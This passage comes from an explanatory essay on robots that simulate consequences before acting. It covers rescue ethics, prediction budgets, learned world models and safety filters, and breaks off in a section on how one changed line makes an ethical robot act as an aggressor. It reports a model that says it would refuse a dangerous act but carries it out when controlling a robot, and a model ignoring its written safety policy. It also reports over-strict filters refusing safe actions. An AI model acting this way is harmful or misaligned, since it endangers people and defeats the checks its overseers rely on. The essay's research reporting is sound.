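Better engineering can get the robot to one of the two people, but somebody still has to decide which one. Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for this because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. They wanted roboticists and ethicists to design and test such robots together. They also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma without one.

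This is a good reason not to program a laboratory robot to save the younger person, but a weaker reason to let it save nobody. The team could have made the robot keep its first choice without favouring any kind of person, and few people would argue that saving one person is worse than saving none. A program can also contain ethical choices without a rule about whom to save, as the NAO robot does when it favours slow walkers.

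If there is one person on each side and nothing else distinguishes them, a coin toss seems fair. The choice is harder when there are two people on one side and one on the other. Most people would save the two, though the philosopher John Taurek denied that anyone is obliged to.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek first supposes that David is his friend. Many people would then think it permissible to give David the drug. But if Taurek had a duty to save the five, liking David would not cancel it. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers would be wrong to give it to a friend instead. So either it is wrong to save the friend, or there was no duty to save the five.

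Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David. The five might tell him that five deaths are worse than one, and David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the five, like David, stands to lose only one life. Taurek thinks David may keep his drug without wronging anyone, and if so, he sees no reason why another owner could not give it to David. When Taurek himself has no preference between David and the five, he is inclined to toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance.

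The main question is whether harms to different people add up to something worse. Taurek thinks they don't, because each loss belongs to someone and nobody suffers the total. The robots' designers assumed that they do, perhaps without meaning to. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes a design that ranks types of agent, such as humans and robots, and adds up the harms within each type to minimise the number of people hurt. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that someone outside the system has to set these priorities. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot also adds up people's safety, so both designs would normally favour two people over one.

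*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that the number of people saved matters, on the ground that Taurek's position leads to inconsistent choices. For example, suppose a robot can save either Ann or Bea, and treats the two options as equal. Then suppose it could also save Cal by saving Bea, with no downside. Saving Bea and Cal is surely better than saving Bea alone, so it should also be better than saving Ann, but Taurek would still toss a coin between Ann and the other two.

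Taurek could reply that the argument assumes what he denies, that these outcomes can be ranked as better or worse without asking for whom. That reply is consistent. But if the robot tosses the same coin whether or not Cal is there, his presence makes no difference to its choice, though his life is at stake as much as Ann's. This seems a strong reason to count him.

Lawlor (2006) writes in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* that people have typically argued as if we must either save the larger group, because numbers matter, or toss a coin, because they don't. One possibility in between is a weighted lottery, in which the robot could draw one of the three names at random and go to that person's side. Bea and Cal would each have a two in three chance of rescue and Ann would have one in three, so Cal's presence would count and Ann would still have a chance. The robot would have to draw only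 once, because a fresh draw every half second would probably leave all three in the hole.

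## Keeping prediction fast and accurate enough

Even with a good rule for choosing whom to save, a robot needs its predictions in time to act on them. Winfield and colleagues therefore worked out how many actions their e-puck robot had time to test in simulation.

### The simulation budget

The simulator on their laptop ran at about 600 times real time, and each round of predictions had half a second. The simulation budget is the total simulated time the robot can afford between one decision and the next:

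*600 × 0.5 s = 300 s*

That is enough to simulate the 30 actions on the team's grid with a look-ahead time of 10 seconds. The team left out the time spent scoring the results, which was negligible compared with the simulation time.

Testing more actions, looking further ahead and deciding more often all use the same limited computing time. A robot that looked 20 seconds ahead could test only 15 actions, and so could one that looked 10 seconds ahead but decided four times a second. The team could not cut the look-ahead time much, because an e-puck needs 10 seconds to drive a metre at full speed and would detect the danger too late to get there. More computers would help, because the simulator takes requests over a network and several machines could share the work.

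### How the cases multiply

Each of the 30 actions is a single move. Waiting for someone to pass and then crossing behind her takes two moves, and simulating such sequences can soon take more time than the robot has. Suppose a robot chooses among 30 actions at each of three moments, which gives 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 possible sequences. If each lasts 10 seconds, the laptop would need seven and a half minutes to simulate them all. Simulating the parts that sequences share only once would cut this to about two and a half minutes, but the robot has to decide within half a second.

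Uncertainty about people has a similar effect. In a second illustration, five people are in the room and each has three possible goals. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations of goals, and the robot has to test every action against all of them. Testing 30 actions takes 7,290 runs, or about two minutes of computing, and a sixth person would triple both the number of runs and the time.

*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), which is about automated driving, notes that *N* agents with *K* options each produce *K* to the power *N* combinations. Its method saves time by adding one agent at a time and extending only the most probable combinations. A rescue robot using this method might miss an improbable combination in which somebody falls. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) points out that, with many agents, no finite set of predictions can cover everything that might happen.

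Winfield's robots avoided both kinds of growth. They predicted one future for each agent and simulated each action as if the robot would stick to it for the whole look-ahead time. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* calls this depth-only search. It defends the shortcut by arguing that the robots' controllers are stateless, meaning that they keep no memory of earlier situations. The robot can still wait and then cross, because it decides again every half second, but it cannot plan to do so. It may also reject a route that would have been safe with one change of course halfway along.

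### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner tested how this amount of prediction affected a robot's own safety. They put six e-pucks in a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One, the predicting robot, had to drive 2 metres to the far end at up to 10 cm a second. The other five were proxy humans, which started in random places and ran the same simple program as H in the rescue trials. The predicting robot counted an action as safe if no proxy human came within 22 cm of it in the simulation.

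For comparison, the team ran the same task without the consequence engine. The robot then drove straight for its goal and swerved only when an obstacle was a few centimetres away. Both versions faced the same starting positions, and the team kept changing which physical robot played which part, so that differences between the machines would even out. Each version made 54 real runs and 88 simulated ones. These are the averages:

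| | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance driven (m) | 1.93 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.45 |
| Time taken (s) | 19.6 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 35.8 |
| Simulations per decision | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

The extra safe seconds in a slower run explain little of the drop in the percentage. Multiplying the averages gives about 5 seconds too close to another robot without the engine and about 0.6 seconds with it. But with the engine, the real robot drove 37% further and took 61% longer. The 22 cm limit was also demanding, since in preliminary runs a safety distance of 20 cm was about the largest that still left the robot a way through.

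Later summaries make these results sound better than they were. Winfield wrote in 2018 that the likelihood of a proxy human coming too close "falls to zero", and his Robohub post, also called *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, gives a mean of zero. That is roughly true of the simulated runs, but the figure for the real runs was about six times higher. The simulated runs were also an easier test, because the same simulator supplied both the robot's predictions and the world it was predicting. Blum and colleagues also had to discard the 10–20% of purely simulated experiments in which a fault in the simulated sensors caused a robot to get stuck on a wall or another robot.

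A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the predicting robot also had better information about its surroundings. It received everyone's position from a motion-capture system, while the robot without the engine relied on infra-red sensors that reached only a few centimetres and could not detect anything 22 cm away. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the better view rather than from prediction. A reactive robot that had the same position data and steered away from anyone nearby would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment also measured how close the robots came to others, not collisions, which the simpler robot mostly avoided by swerving.

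### Simulating only what is near

The predicting robot needed only about nine simulations per decision, well below the 30 its budget allowed, largely because it used an attention area, a zone around the robot that is shorter behind it than in front. The engine doesn't simulate actions that would end outside this zone or robots that are beyond its edge. Blum and colleagues chose the zone's size by trial and error in simulation and based its shape on how prey animals watch their surroundings.

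The zone suits a robot that is protecting itself, because someone far away or behind it is unlikely to reach it soon. It suits a rescue robot less well, because a person walking towards a hole on the far side of the room would be outside the zone, and the engine would never simulate her fall. A rescue robot would probably also need to monitor the area around each hazard.

Another way to limit computation is to predict the movements of only the people who most urgently need attention. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery-type robot that models only the two people it would collide with soonest and treats everyone else as a stationary obstacle. This is again a sensible way to avoid people, but it is poorly suited to noticing that a third person is in trouble.

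### Why looking too far ahead stops the robot

Blum and colleagues also let the look-ahead time vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds, separately for each action. The engine extended an action's next simulation by 50% if the action looked safe, but shortened the simulation by 20% and reran it immediately if the action looked dangerous. A near-collision 13 seconds away would show up in a 15-second simulation but not in the 12-second repeat, so the robot could go ahead and check again half a second later.

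Even with unlimited computing power, a robot would have to ignore dangers predicted too far ahead, because the further a simulation runs, the more likely it is that somebody comes too close at some point. Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening in each simulated second, whatever the robot does. Of 30 actions, about 18 would stay safe for 10 seconds, but only one or two would stay safe for a minute, and almost never would any stay safe for two minutes. Blum and colleagues describe a robot with no safe action left as effectively paralysed.

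Blum and colleagues' scoring rule subtracts the same large penalty from every dangerous action and then picks the action with the highest score. If all the actions are dangerous, the penalties cancel out, and the robot heads for its goal as if it had simulated nothing. They suggest giving less weight to dangers further in the future, so that the actions' scores would differ again. They did not need to do this because limited computation kept their look-ahead time short.

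A robot can get stuck even with a short look-ahead time if the crowd is dense enough. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem. Beyond a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. Samavi and colleagues attribute this to planners that predict people's paths without accounting for how people react to the robot. People normally make room, so a robot that ignores this will treat gaps as closed when they are about to open.

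Freezing was still a key challenge for *HiCrowd* (2026), whose robot freezes less by following people going its way. That would not help a rescue robot that has to cross the flow of people. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled tests at higher densities, so it is unclear how far their success would carry over to them.

### The reality gap

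Predictions also get less accurate as they reach further ahead. To measure the reality gap, Blum and colleagues let six robots drive around for 489 seconds and compared their paths with the simulator's predictions. The median error grew steadily with the length of the prediction, even as a share of the distance travelled. The team thought the main cause was the tracking system, not the simulator. The system's calibration plate had been placed by hand, and all the coordinates were rotated by about 3°. Over the length of the arena, that moves the end of a wall by more than 11 cm, half the robot's safety distance.

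As in the rescue trials, the engine limited such errors by making new predictions every half second. This works less well when the starting conditions are wrong, because the same mistake affects every new prediction.

*Do My Samples Help?* (Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) shows that frequent replanning can make up for some simulator errors but not others. The planner in the study controls a robot arm by testing thousands of movements at once in a physics simulator. In simulated tests of pushing a block, moderate errors in the block's mass or friction hardly mattered when the planner made a new plan ten times a second, but they mattered more when it planned less often. When the real arm tried to balance a ball on a plate, the simulated ball started each round rolling too slowly, so the arm reacted too late. Planning twice as often did not help. The solution was to let the simulation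 run for 12 steps, until the ball was rolling properly, before scoring any movements.

In a third task, the arm hit a puck towards a target. It could not correct the puck's path after the hit, and a wrong value for friction caused large misses. In a rescue, the robot can correct its course for most of the approach, as the arm could with the block. Once too little time remains to reach the person, a better prediction no longer helps, as with the puck after the hit.

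Dierking and colleagues also found that testing more actions was often a poor use of computation. When other objects kept blocking the camera's view of the block, the arm did better with 600 actions tested from each of 16 possible block positions than with 9,600 actions tested from the single best estimate, although both options ran 9,600 tests. This suggests that a robot near a hole should simulate several places where the person might be before it tests more places to drive to.

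A robot can also measure how wrong its predictions have been and keep farther from people when the errors are larger. *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 300 pairs of simulated runs. It used model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part and plans again. The share of runs with physical contact fell from 10.0% to 1.33%, and the average journey took 0.68 seconds longer. That delay is acceptable for a robot avoiding people, but it may be too long for one trying to rescue someone.

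*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) compared predictors for robots sharing tight spaces with people. People moved more smoothly when the prediction errors were smaller, but they were no more productive and did not report less discomfort.

### What faster simulators change

Simulators have become much faster since 2014. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven simulators on one consumer graphics card. The fastest computed 11.1 million steps a second for a simulated robot arm, with each step covering a hundredth of a second. That is about 111,000 seconds of simulated time per real second, or 185 times the rate of Winfield's laptop.

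A rescue robot could not use all of this speed, however, because the card reached that total by running 131,072 copies of the arm side by side. Each copy ran slightly slower than real time, so a 10-second prediction would have taken about 12 seconds. A robot that decides twice a second needs every run to finish within half a second, no matter how many it can run at once. The laptop handled far fewer simulations, but it could finish a 10-second run in a sixtieth of a second.

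Detailed physics makes fast prediction harder. Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, found that simulating the physics took up most of the planning time. Steps longer than 0.025 seconds made the simulation unstable, so the team had to predict less far ahead to keep up with the real arm. In their simulated pushing tests, they predicted at most 0.625 seconds ahead. Predicting ten seconds ahead would take at least 400 steps. Wheeled robots on a flat floor need much simpler physics, which is a large part of why Winfield's laptop could simulate so far ahead.

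Fast simulators can still predict real outcomes inaccurately. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and repeated the test in seven simulators. After 5 seconds, the cubes in six of the simulators were on average 2.5 to 5.4 cm from where the real ones lay. In the seventh, friction failed to slow the cubes and the error was over 2 metres.

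Three of the simulators also gave different results when Zhang and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings. An investigator who reran a scene recorded by the ethical black box described earlier might therefore get a different prediction from the one the robot had acted on, so the black box would have to store the predictions as well as the positions.

### Leaving the laboratory

The corridor robot had advantages that a hospital robot would not have. As in the rescue trials, it had near-perfect tracking, a flat floor, and walls that were already in its simulator, and the people were represented by robots of the same model running a known program.

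Blum and colleagues say that, under these conditions, adding agents with the same controllers would take very little extra computation, because the simulator handles large numbers of them well. But they had not solved the growth in the number of possible action sequences, and they warn that their method would not scale well to robots with more complicated behaviour. The team hoped to use learned models eventually, but these could not yet match the simulator's precision.

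Locating people with cameras is a separate difficulty, because processing the images would take computing power from the simulator and cameras are far less accurate than motion capture. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, used video of real pedestrians from fixed cameras above two streets and placed imaginary stationary robots in the scenes. Their best method located people with a typical error of 0.5 to 0.6 metres, more than twice the corridor robot's safety distance. It detected only 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other.

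The imaginary robots were supposed to stop whenever someone came within half a metre. In the better of the two scenes, they kept moving for 41% of the time they should have been stopped. Adding a margin for uncertainty reduced this to 15%, but raised the share of time they spent stopped unnecessarily from 1% to 12%. High camera angles are hard for this kind of detector, so a robot with a camera at head height might do better, although a person standing in front of it could block its view.

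Samavi and colleagues have shown that a robot can predict and plan among real people using only its own sensors. Their robot carried a laser scanner and a powerful laptop, and travelled around a university campus in Munich without a map prepared in advance. It predicted 2 seconds ahead, compared with 10 for the e-puck, and planned about ten times a second. It covered 6.73 km in just under two hours, and its operators had to take over 49 times, about once every 137 metres.

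More than half of those takeovers happened on pavements. Samavi and colleagues think this was mainly because the robot could not detect steps going down, so it sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. The 2014 robot did not have this problem because its programmers had given it the location of the hole. Without that information, a robot that cannot detect a drop cannot predict that a person will fall into it.

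## Replacing the hand-built simulator with a learned one

The e-puck's programmers could describe its simple arena by hand. A simulator for an open bag of sweets would be much harder to write, because whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag bends and slides. A robot can instead use a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will change in response to actions. (Winfield and colleagues used the same term in 2014 for the hand-written map inside their simulator.) The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) excludes networks that only recognise what is in an image, because a world model has to represent change over time.

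### Learning what a spill looks like

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) taught a Franka robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 attempts with two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled the Skittles in the other 150.

An existing vision network, the encoder, turned each pair of images into a long list of numbers called a latent state. A second network took the last few latent states and the arm's commands, and predicted the next latent state. During training, the team compared each prediction with the latent state of the images the cameras recorded next, and adjusted the second network to reduce the difference.

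Such a network may predict a spill, but it does not rate the spill as bad. The team therefore labelled the images that showed spilled sweets and trained a classifier to give those scenes a negative score and all others a positive one.

A classifier like this reacts too late to be much use alone. In a simulated test, an arm reached for a block and knocked two others. The classifier registered a failure at step 28, when they had fallen over, but nothing the arm did after step 14 could have kept them up. To catch the earlier moment, the team trained another network to estimate a value for each scene:

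*value of a scene = the lower of (its own score) and (the value of the next scene after the best available action)*

Suppose the arm has just yanked the closed end of the bag upwards. Nothing has spilled yet, so the scene scores 0.8. But if even the best next action leads to a scene worth −0.2, the present scene is also worth −0.2, because the arm can no longer prevent a spill.

Fifteen times a second, the world model predicted the scene that would follow the next command. If the predicted scene's value was above 0.3, the arm carried out the command. Otherwise the arm switched to a safety policy, a controller trained to keep the value as high as possible. This arrangement, called a safety filter, works with any source of commands, including a person with a joystick.

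The team tested the filter on a controller that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A better controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

### The consequence engine with learned parts

The filter follows the same steps as the consequence engine:

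| Step | E-puck, 2014 | Arm with the bag, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the scene | Motion capture gives positions to a simulator | Encoder turns camera images into a latent state |
| Predict | Simulator runs about 30 actions for 10 seconds each | World model predicts one step after the proposed command |
| Judge | Hand-written functions score the outcomes | Trained network estimates whether failure is still avoidable |
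| Act | Robot takes the best-scoring action | Arm carries out the command or a safer substitute |

The arm needs to predict only one step because the value network has learned, from many simulated sequences, what tends to follow each scene. Most of the simulation takes place during training, so the arm is much less constrained than the e-puck by how much it can simulate before acting. However, the arm is harder to adapt. A programmer could move the e-puck's hole by changing a few coordinates, but handling a new kind of failure with the arm requires training a new value network.

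### How much the prediction adds

The 2014 trials never compared the rescuer with a robot that had the same information but no simulation. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a learned system.

One robot uses a single model that both proposes movements and generates video of what may follow. The model proposes 16 commands at a time, covering roughly a second, and generates a rough picture of the result. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, takes the current camera views, the arm's position, the commands and the predicted picture, and gives the commands a risk score. If the score is too high, the arm backs away a little and the model proposes new commands. The check adds 32 milliseconds to each decision.

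To train Safe-Guard, the team spoiled good movements, for example by loosening the grip or aiming too low. They ran these movements, mostly in simulators, and recorded what the robot hit or dropped. This gave them about 25,000 labelled examples.

They then staged hazards for a real UR7e arm, with 60 runs for each version of the system:

| Check before moving | Runs in which the hazard occurred |
|---|---|
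| None | 43 |
| Collision check using a depth camera | 19 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted pictures | 13 |
| Safe-Guard | 6 |

Safe-Guard also raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs with no obstacle. The arm completed 74.0% of its ordinary tasks with Safe-Guard on and 75.5% without it.

Prediction helped, but most of the improvement came without it. A judge trained on real accidents prevented 30 of the 43 hazards using only the present scene and the commands. The predicted pictures helped most with objects that slip or fall, probably because the arm's planned position already reveals most collisions.

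### Language models as judges

A trained classifier recognises only the failures in its training data. A language model's training text covers far more kinds of harm, but the model is poor at predicting what a list of motor commands will do. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) therefore used a separate learned model to predict the outcome and a language model to judge it.

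A Franka robot arm had a controller that could pick up a cup in several ways, not all of them suitable. For each decision, the system drew 100 plans from the controller and reduced them to six distinct ones. A world model predicted the result of each. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, had learned to describe these predictions in words, such as that the robot grasps the cup by the handle. It then chose the plan whose description best suited the instruction.

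On three tasks with 20 trials each, the success rate rose from 10–30% to 70–80%. With the vision-language model but no world model, it was only 20–40%. Prediction mattered much more here than it did for Safe-Guard, possibly because Safe-Guard had far more examples from which to learn the effects of commands.

The best evidence for using language came when the team changed the instructions to say that the cup's handle was covered in oil, which made the usual grasp wrong. The language-based system still succeeded in 80% of trials. A classifier that had matched it at 80% on the original instruction fell to zero, because it had learned which grasps were good and could not take the oil into account.

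This flexibility made decisions slow. Each one took 3.7 seconds, long enough for a person walking at normal speed to cover about 5 metres. The world model accounted for only 0.1 seconds of that time.

Some newer systems skip the prediction and use a faster model to check whether actions are safe. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested current general-purpose models as robot controllers on tasks that contained a hazard, such as carrying a drink past a laptop. Without extra checks, the models caused harm, or came close to it, in 9% to 77% of runs. The team then added a small model that scored the task, each action and each release of the gripper for safety. With it, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2% to zero in 276 simulated runs, and the average run took less than 2% longer.

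The fast model judges an action from the current camera images, without simulating what will follow. That is enough when the danger is obvious from the scene and the action, as when a robot is about to lower a phone into water, but is less likely to be enough when the danger depends on where a moving person will be in five seconds.

A separate check also matters because a model can identify an action as dangerous and still take it. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a model that answers no when asked if it would put a knife in a toy basket that children reach into, but reaches for the knife when given the same instruction while controlling a robot. In 15 trials of three such tasks, GPT-6 Astra never refused, and it completed the harmful act in four trials.

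### Rules in ordinary language

A language model can also take its rules as text. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues call such a set of rules a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They start from Asimov's three laws, but either people or a model can write the constitutions. An automatic process then tests the rules on difficult questions and amends them, which tends to make them more general. They measured the results on ASIMOV, a benchmark of safety questions they built.

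A constitution is easier to read than the ordered comparisons in Bremner and colleagues' robot, and it can cover situations that nobody has turned into measurements. But the robot had to follow those comparisons because they ran as code, whereas a model may not follow a written rule. Zhu and colleagues gave their controllers and their judge the same written safety policy, and report that Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore it in some simulated runs. A model checker ruled out this kind of failure in advance for the comparisons, but it could not do so for a model given a written policy.

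### Who comes to harm in the predictions

The 2014 robot predicted that someone else would come to harm through no action of its own. Few of the learned systems predict harm to a person at all:

| Study | Predicted harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Objects: spilled sweets, toppled blocks | Replaces the command |
| Shan and colleagues | Almost all to objects; some simulated cases of a knife near a hand | Backs away |
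| Wu and colleagues | Failure of the task or of the user's wishes | Picks another plan |

*NavThinker* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its robot chooses between going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping, nearly the same choices as in Winfield's example of the hole. A world model predicts how each action will change the scene, and it has also learned to forecast where people will walk. In simulated buildings, the robot collided with people in 39.1% of runs, against 41.2% for the best earlier learned method and 39.8% for a simple rule-based one. It reached its goal much more often than the rule-based robot, but it was only slightly safer for people. The predictions feed into a trained controller instead of a separate ethical layer, so no component is designed to forbid an action.

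In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) predicted an injury directly, but only to test a robot before people use it. They adapted Veo, a video generator, to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would record if it made given movements, then edited hazards into the starting image. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand. The team repeated the scene with real props and saw the same behaviour.

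In all these cases the robot itself would cause the harm, and it could avoid doing so by doing something else or nothing. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a dataset about injuries to people, counts refusing or staying still as the safe response. Ten families of robot models scored 100% unsafe under its strictest criterion, but that criterion counts almost any movement as unsafe, so it would also have failed the e-puck that drove over to save H.

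The robot in *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) responds to an accident it has not caused. It sees a ceiling fixture that has come partly loose, predicts that the fixture will fall, and brakes before it does. Only the robot is in danger. If a person were under the fixture, the prediction would be much the same, but the robot would also need an ethical rule and a way to help.

The tasks in the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark are the closest to those in the rescue experiments. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based its scenarios on reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case, and the model has to judge whether telling her would reduce the risk. In other questions, the model watches generated videos of accidents and has to identify the last moment at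 which someone could have prevented the injury.

On average, the leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in 92% of the written scenarios. The best of them scored only 74% when judging whether an action was safe. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last chance to intervene was within half a second of the human answer. Newer models may well do better. But the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise the need for a rescue, not whether a robot can carry one out, because the models only answer questions.

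Learned prediction therefore continues the prediction half of the 2014 work much more than the rescue half, probably in part because data on accidents to people is hard to collect. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, a filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. Researchers can spill 150 bags of sweets in a laboratory, but they cannot let people fall into a hole. They have to use simulated hands, generated videos and props instead, and it is hard to know how well these represent real accidents.

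### What the robot gains and loses

A world model lets a robot work from ordinary cameras, without motion capture or a hand-made map, and predict the behaviour of things that are hard to describe in equations. It can also handle some changes of scene. The filter trained on a red Skittles bag still worked with green and purple ones, and on a table with a black cloth.

A learned simulator does not by itself find harms that nobody has listed. Someone had to label the spills for one system and define the hazards for the other. The language model allowed a robot to deal with the oily handle, though a person had mentioned the oil. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) observes that most safety filters still assume that the relevant hazards are already known.

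A learned simulator also represents the scene in a form people can't read. The e-puck's simulator held positions and headings, which an investigator could check against a video. The latent state for the bag of sweets holds 98,304 numbers, none of which means "the bag is tilted". Bremner and colleagues' rules need facts such as the person's distance from the hazard, which can't be read directly from a latent state. Hu and colleagues recovered some facts of this kind by training extra networks to turn latent states back into distances and people's paths. Written rules could use these outputs, but would then depend on the extra networks being right.

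Errors are also harder to predict, because an error rate measured in one setting is of limited help in a new one. On new examples from familiar tasks, Safe-Guard detected 92.5% of hazards and wrongly flagged 8.1% of safe movements. On four tasks it had not seen, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hazardous and safe movements, dropped from 92.1% to 75.9%. The filter for Skittles failed to stop spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues think the encoder recognised these as bags of sweets, but the world model had never learned how their stiffer material moves.

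### When the predicted future looks right and is wrong

A hand-built simulator usually fails in ways that an engineer can trace, but a learned world model can produce a convincing scene that would never happen. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses "hallucination" for output that is fluent and plausible but does not match reality, and explains that a mistake in the encoder grows as it passes through the later stages. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a robot's model loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of sight. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot detects the obstacle too late to stop.

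A judge that sees only the prediction cannot catch this, because a clear path is exactly what a safe action should produce.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often world models show a task succeeding when it should fail. They took recordings of robots doing tasks successfully and altered the commands so that the task should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing an object early. Six models driven by motor commands showed the failure in only 12.8% to 48.7% of the tests. In the rest, the generated video showed the task succeeding, so a perfect judge of those videos would have approved between half and seven-eighths of the actions that were bound to fail.

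The researchers call this optimism bias and attribute it to training data in which robots nearly always succeed. More training of the same kind made the bias worse. After further training on recordings of a particular humanoid, one model completed 92% of normal tasks in its videos, up from 14%, but preserved failures in 23.1% of tests, down from 48.7%. A larger model did no better, preserving failures in 12.8% of tests.

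These figures come from short tabletop tasks, so they do not give the error rate of any safety filter. The direction of the error can also vary. In Google DeepMind's tests, Veo ranked eight versions of a robot's controller accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. It also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Accurate ranking is enough for choosing the best controller, but a robot that must approve or reject a single movement needs the prediction for that movement to be right.

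The same bias would be dangerous when someone is walking towards a hole. Most people see the hole and go round it, so a world model trained on ordinary recordings would probably learn to predict that. It would be right about nearly everyone, but wrong about someone distracted by a phone. Winfield's crude assumption that people are unaware of danger makes the safer mistake of predicting falls for people who would have avoided the hole.

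One defence is to train the judge on what really happened. Shan and colleagues paired each predicted picture with the recorded result of the same commands, so Safe-Guard could learn when a reassuring picture is unreliable. Safe-Guard also takes the commands as input. Its accuracy fell by 10.9 points when the team swapped in the wrong picture and by 36.8 points when they swapped in the wrong commands. A general language model that looks only at generated video has neither protection. A separate judge may not help at all when something blocks the cameras' view. *DreamTrue* (2026) acknowledges that its video generator may then produce a physically wrong interaction and its learned judge may reward it.

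Another defence is to track how uncertain the robot's predictions are. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that ordinary filters can classify an unfamiliar danger as safe with high confidence. Their filter treats high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard and steers the robot back towards familiar situations. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the cameras show next, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow.

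Caution has drawbacks even for a robot that handles objects. A safety filter that is too strict refuses safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) found that how often this happens depends on what the latent state contains. Of three existing designs, the one that refused the fewest safe actions had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Stopping can also do harm, for example by spilling a hot drink.

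The problem is worse for a robot meant to rescue people, because a filter that makes it stop or retreat to familiar situations when predictions are uncertain relies on those choices being safe. If a person is walking towards a hole and the robot cannot tell whether she has seen it, standing still is the action most likely to let her fall.

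## Guarding against the same predictions being used to harm

A robot that can predict how to keep a person out of a hole can use the same predictions to get her into it. Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing a single line of its program, as they reported in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, posted in 2016 and presented in revised form in 2018.

### A shell game with two robots

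Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a woman betting against a swindler on which cup hides a ball. Her robot assistant has X-ray vision, so it can point out the correct cup and stop her when she reaches for the wrong one.

In the laboratory, one NAO robot played the woman and another played the assistant. Two marked places on the floor, left and right, served as response buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. Before each trial, the experimenters told only the assistant which button was correct. They sent the robot playing the woman towards one of the buttons. A correct press counted as a reward and a wrong one as a penalty.

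About once a second, the assistant tested five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It predicted paths much as the rescue robot had, with both robots stopping if they came within half a metre of each other, but it inferred the proxy's destination from its direction of movement instead of its gaze. When testing a pointing action, it assumed that the proxy would go to the button the assistant pointed to.

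The assistant scored each robot's final position with the same safety function as in the rescue experiments, but measured the distance from the wrong button instead of from a hazard. A robot on the wrong button scores 0.08, and one well away from it scores almost 1. The line that changed was the one that turned these two scores into a value for the outcome:

- Helper: *value = proxy's score*
- Competitor: *value = assistant's own score*
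- Aggressor: *value = −(proxy's score)*

The assistant carried out the action with the highest value only if that value exceeded the lowest by more than 0.2. The 2016 preprint on the rescue experiments describes the margin the same way, which makes it more likely that the rescuer used it too.

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted three runs of each combination:

| Version | Proxy sets off for the correct button | Proxy sets off for the wrong button |
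|---|---|---|
| Helper | Does nothing; proxy reaches the correct button | Points to the correct button; proxy switches to it |
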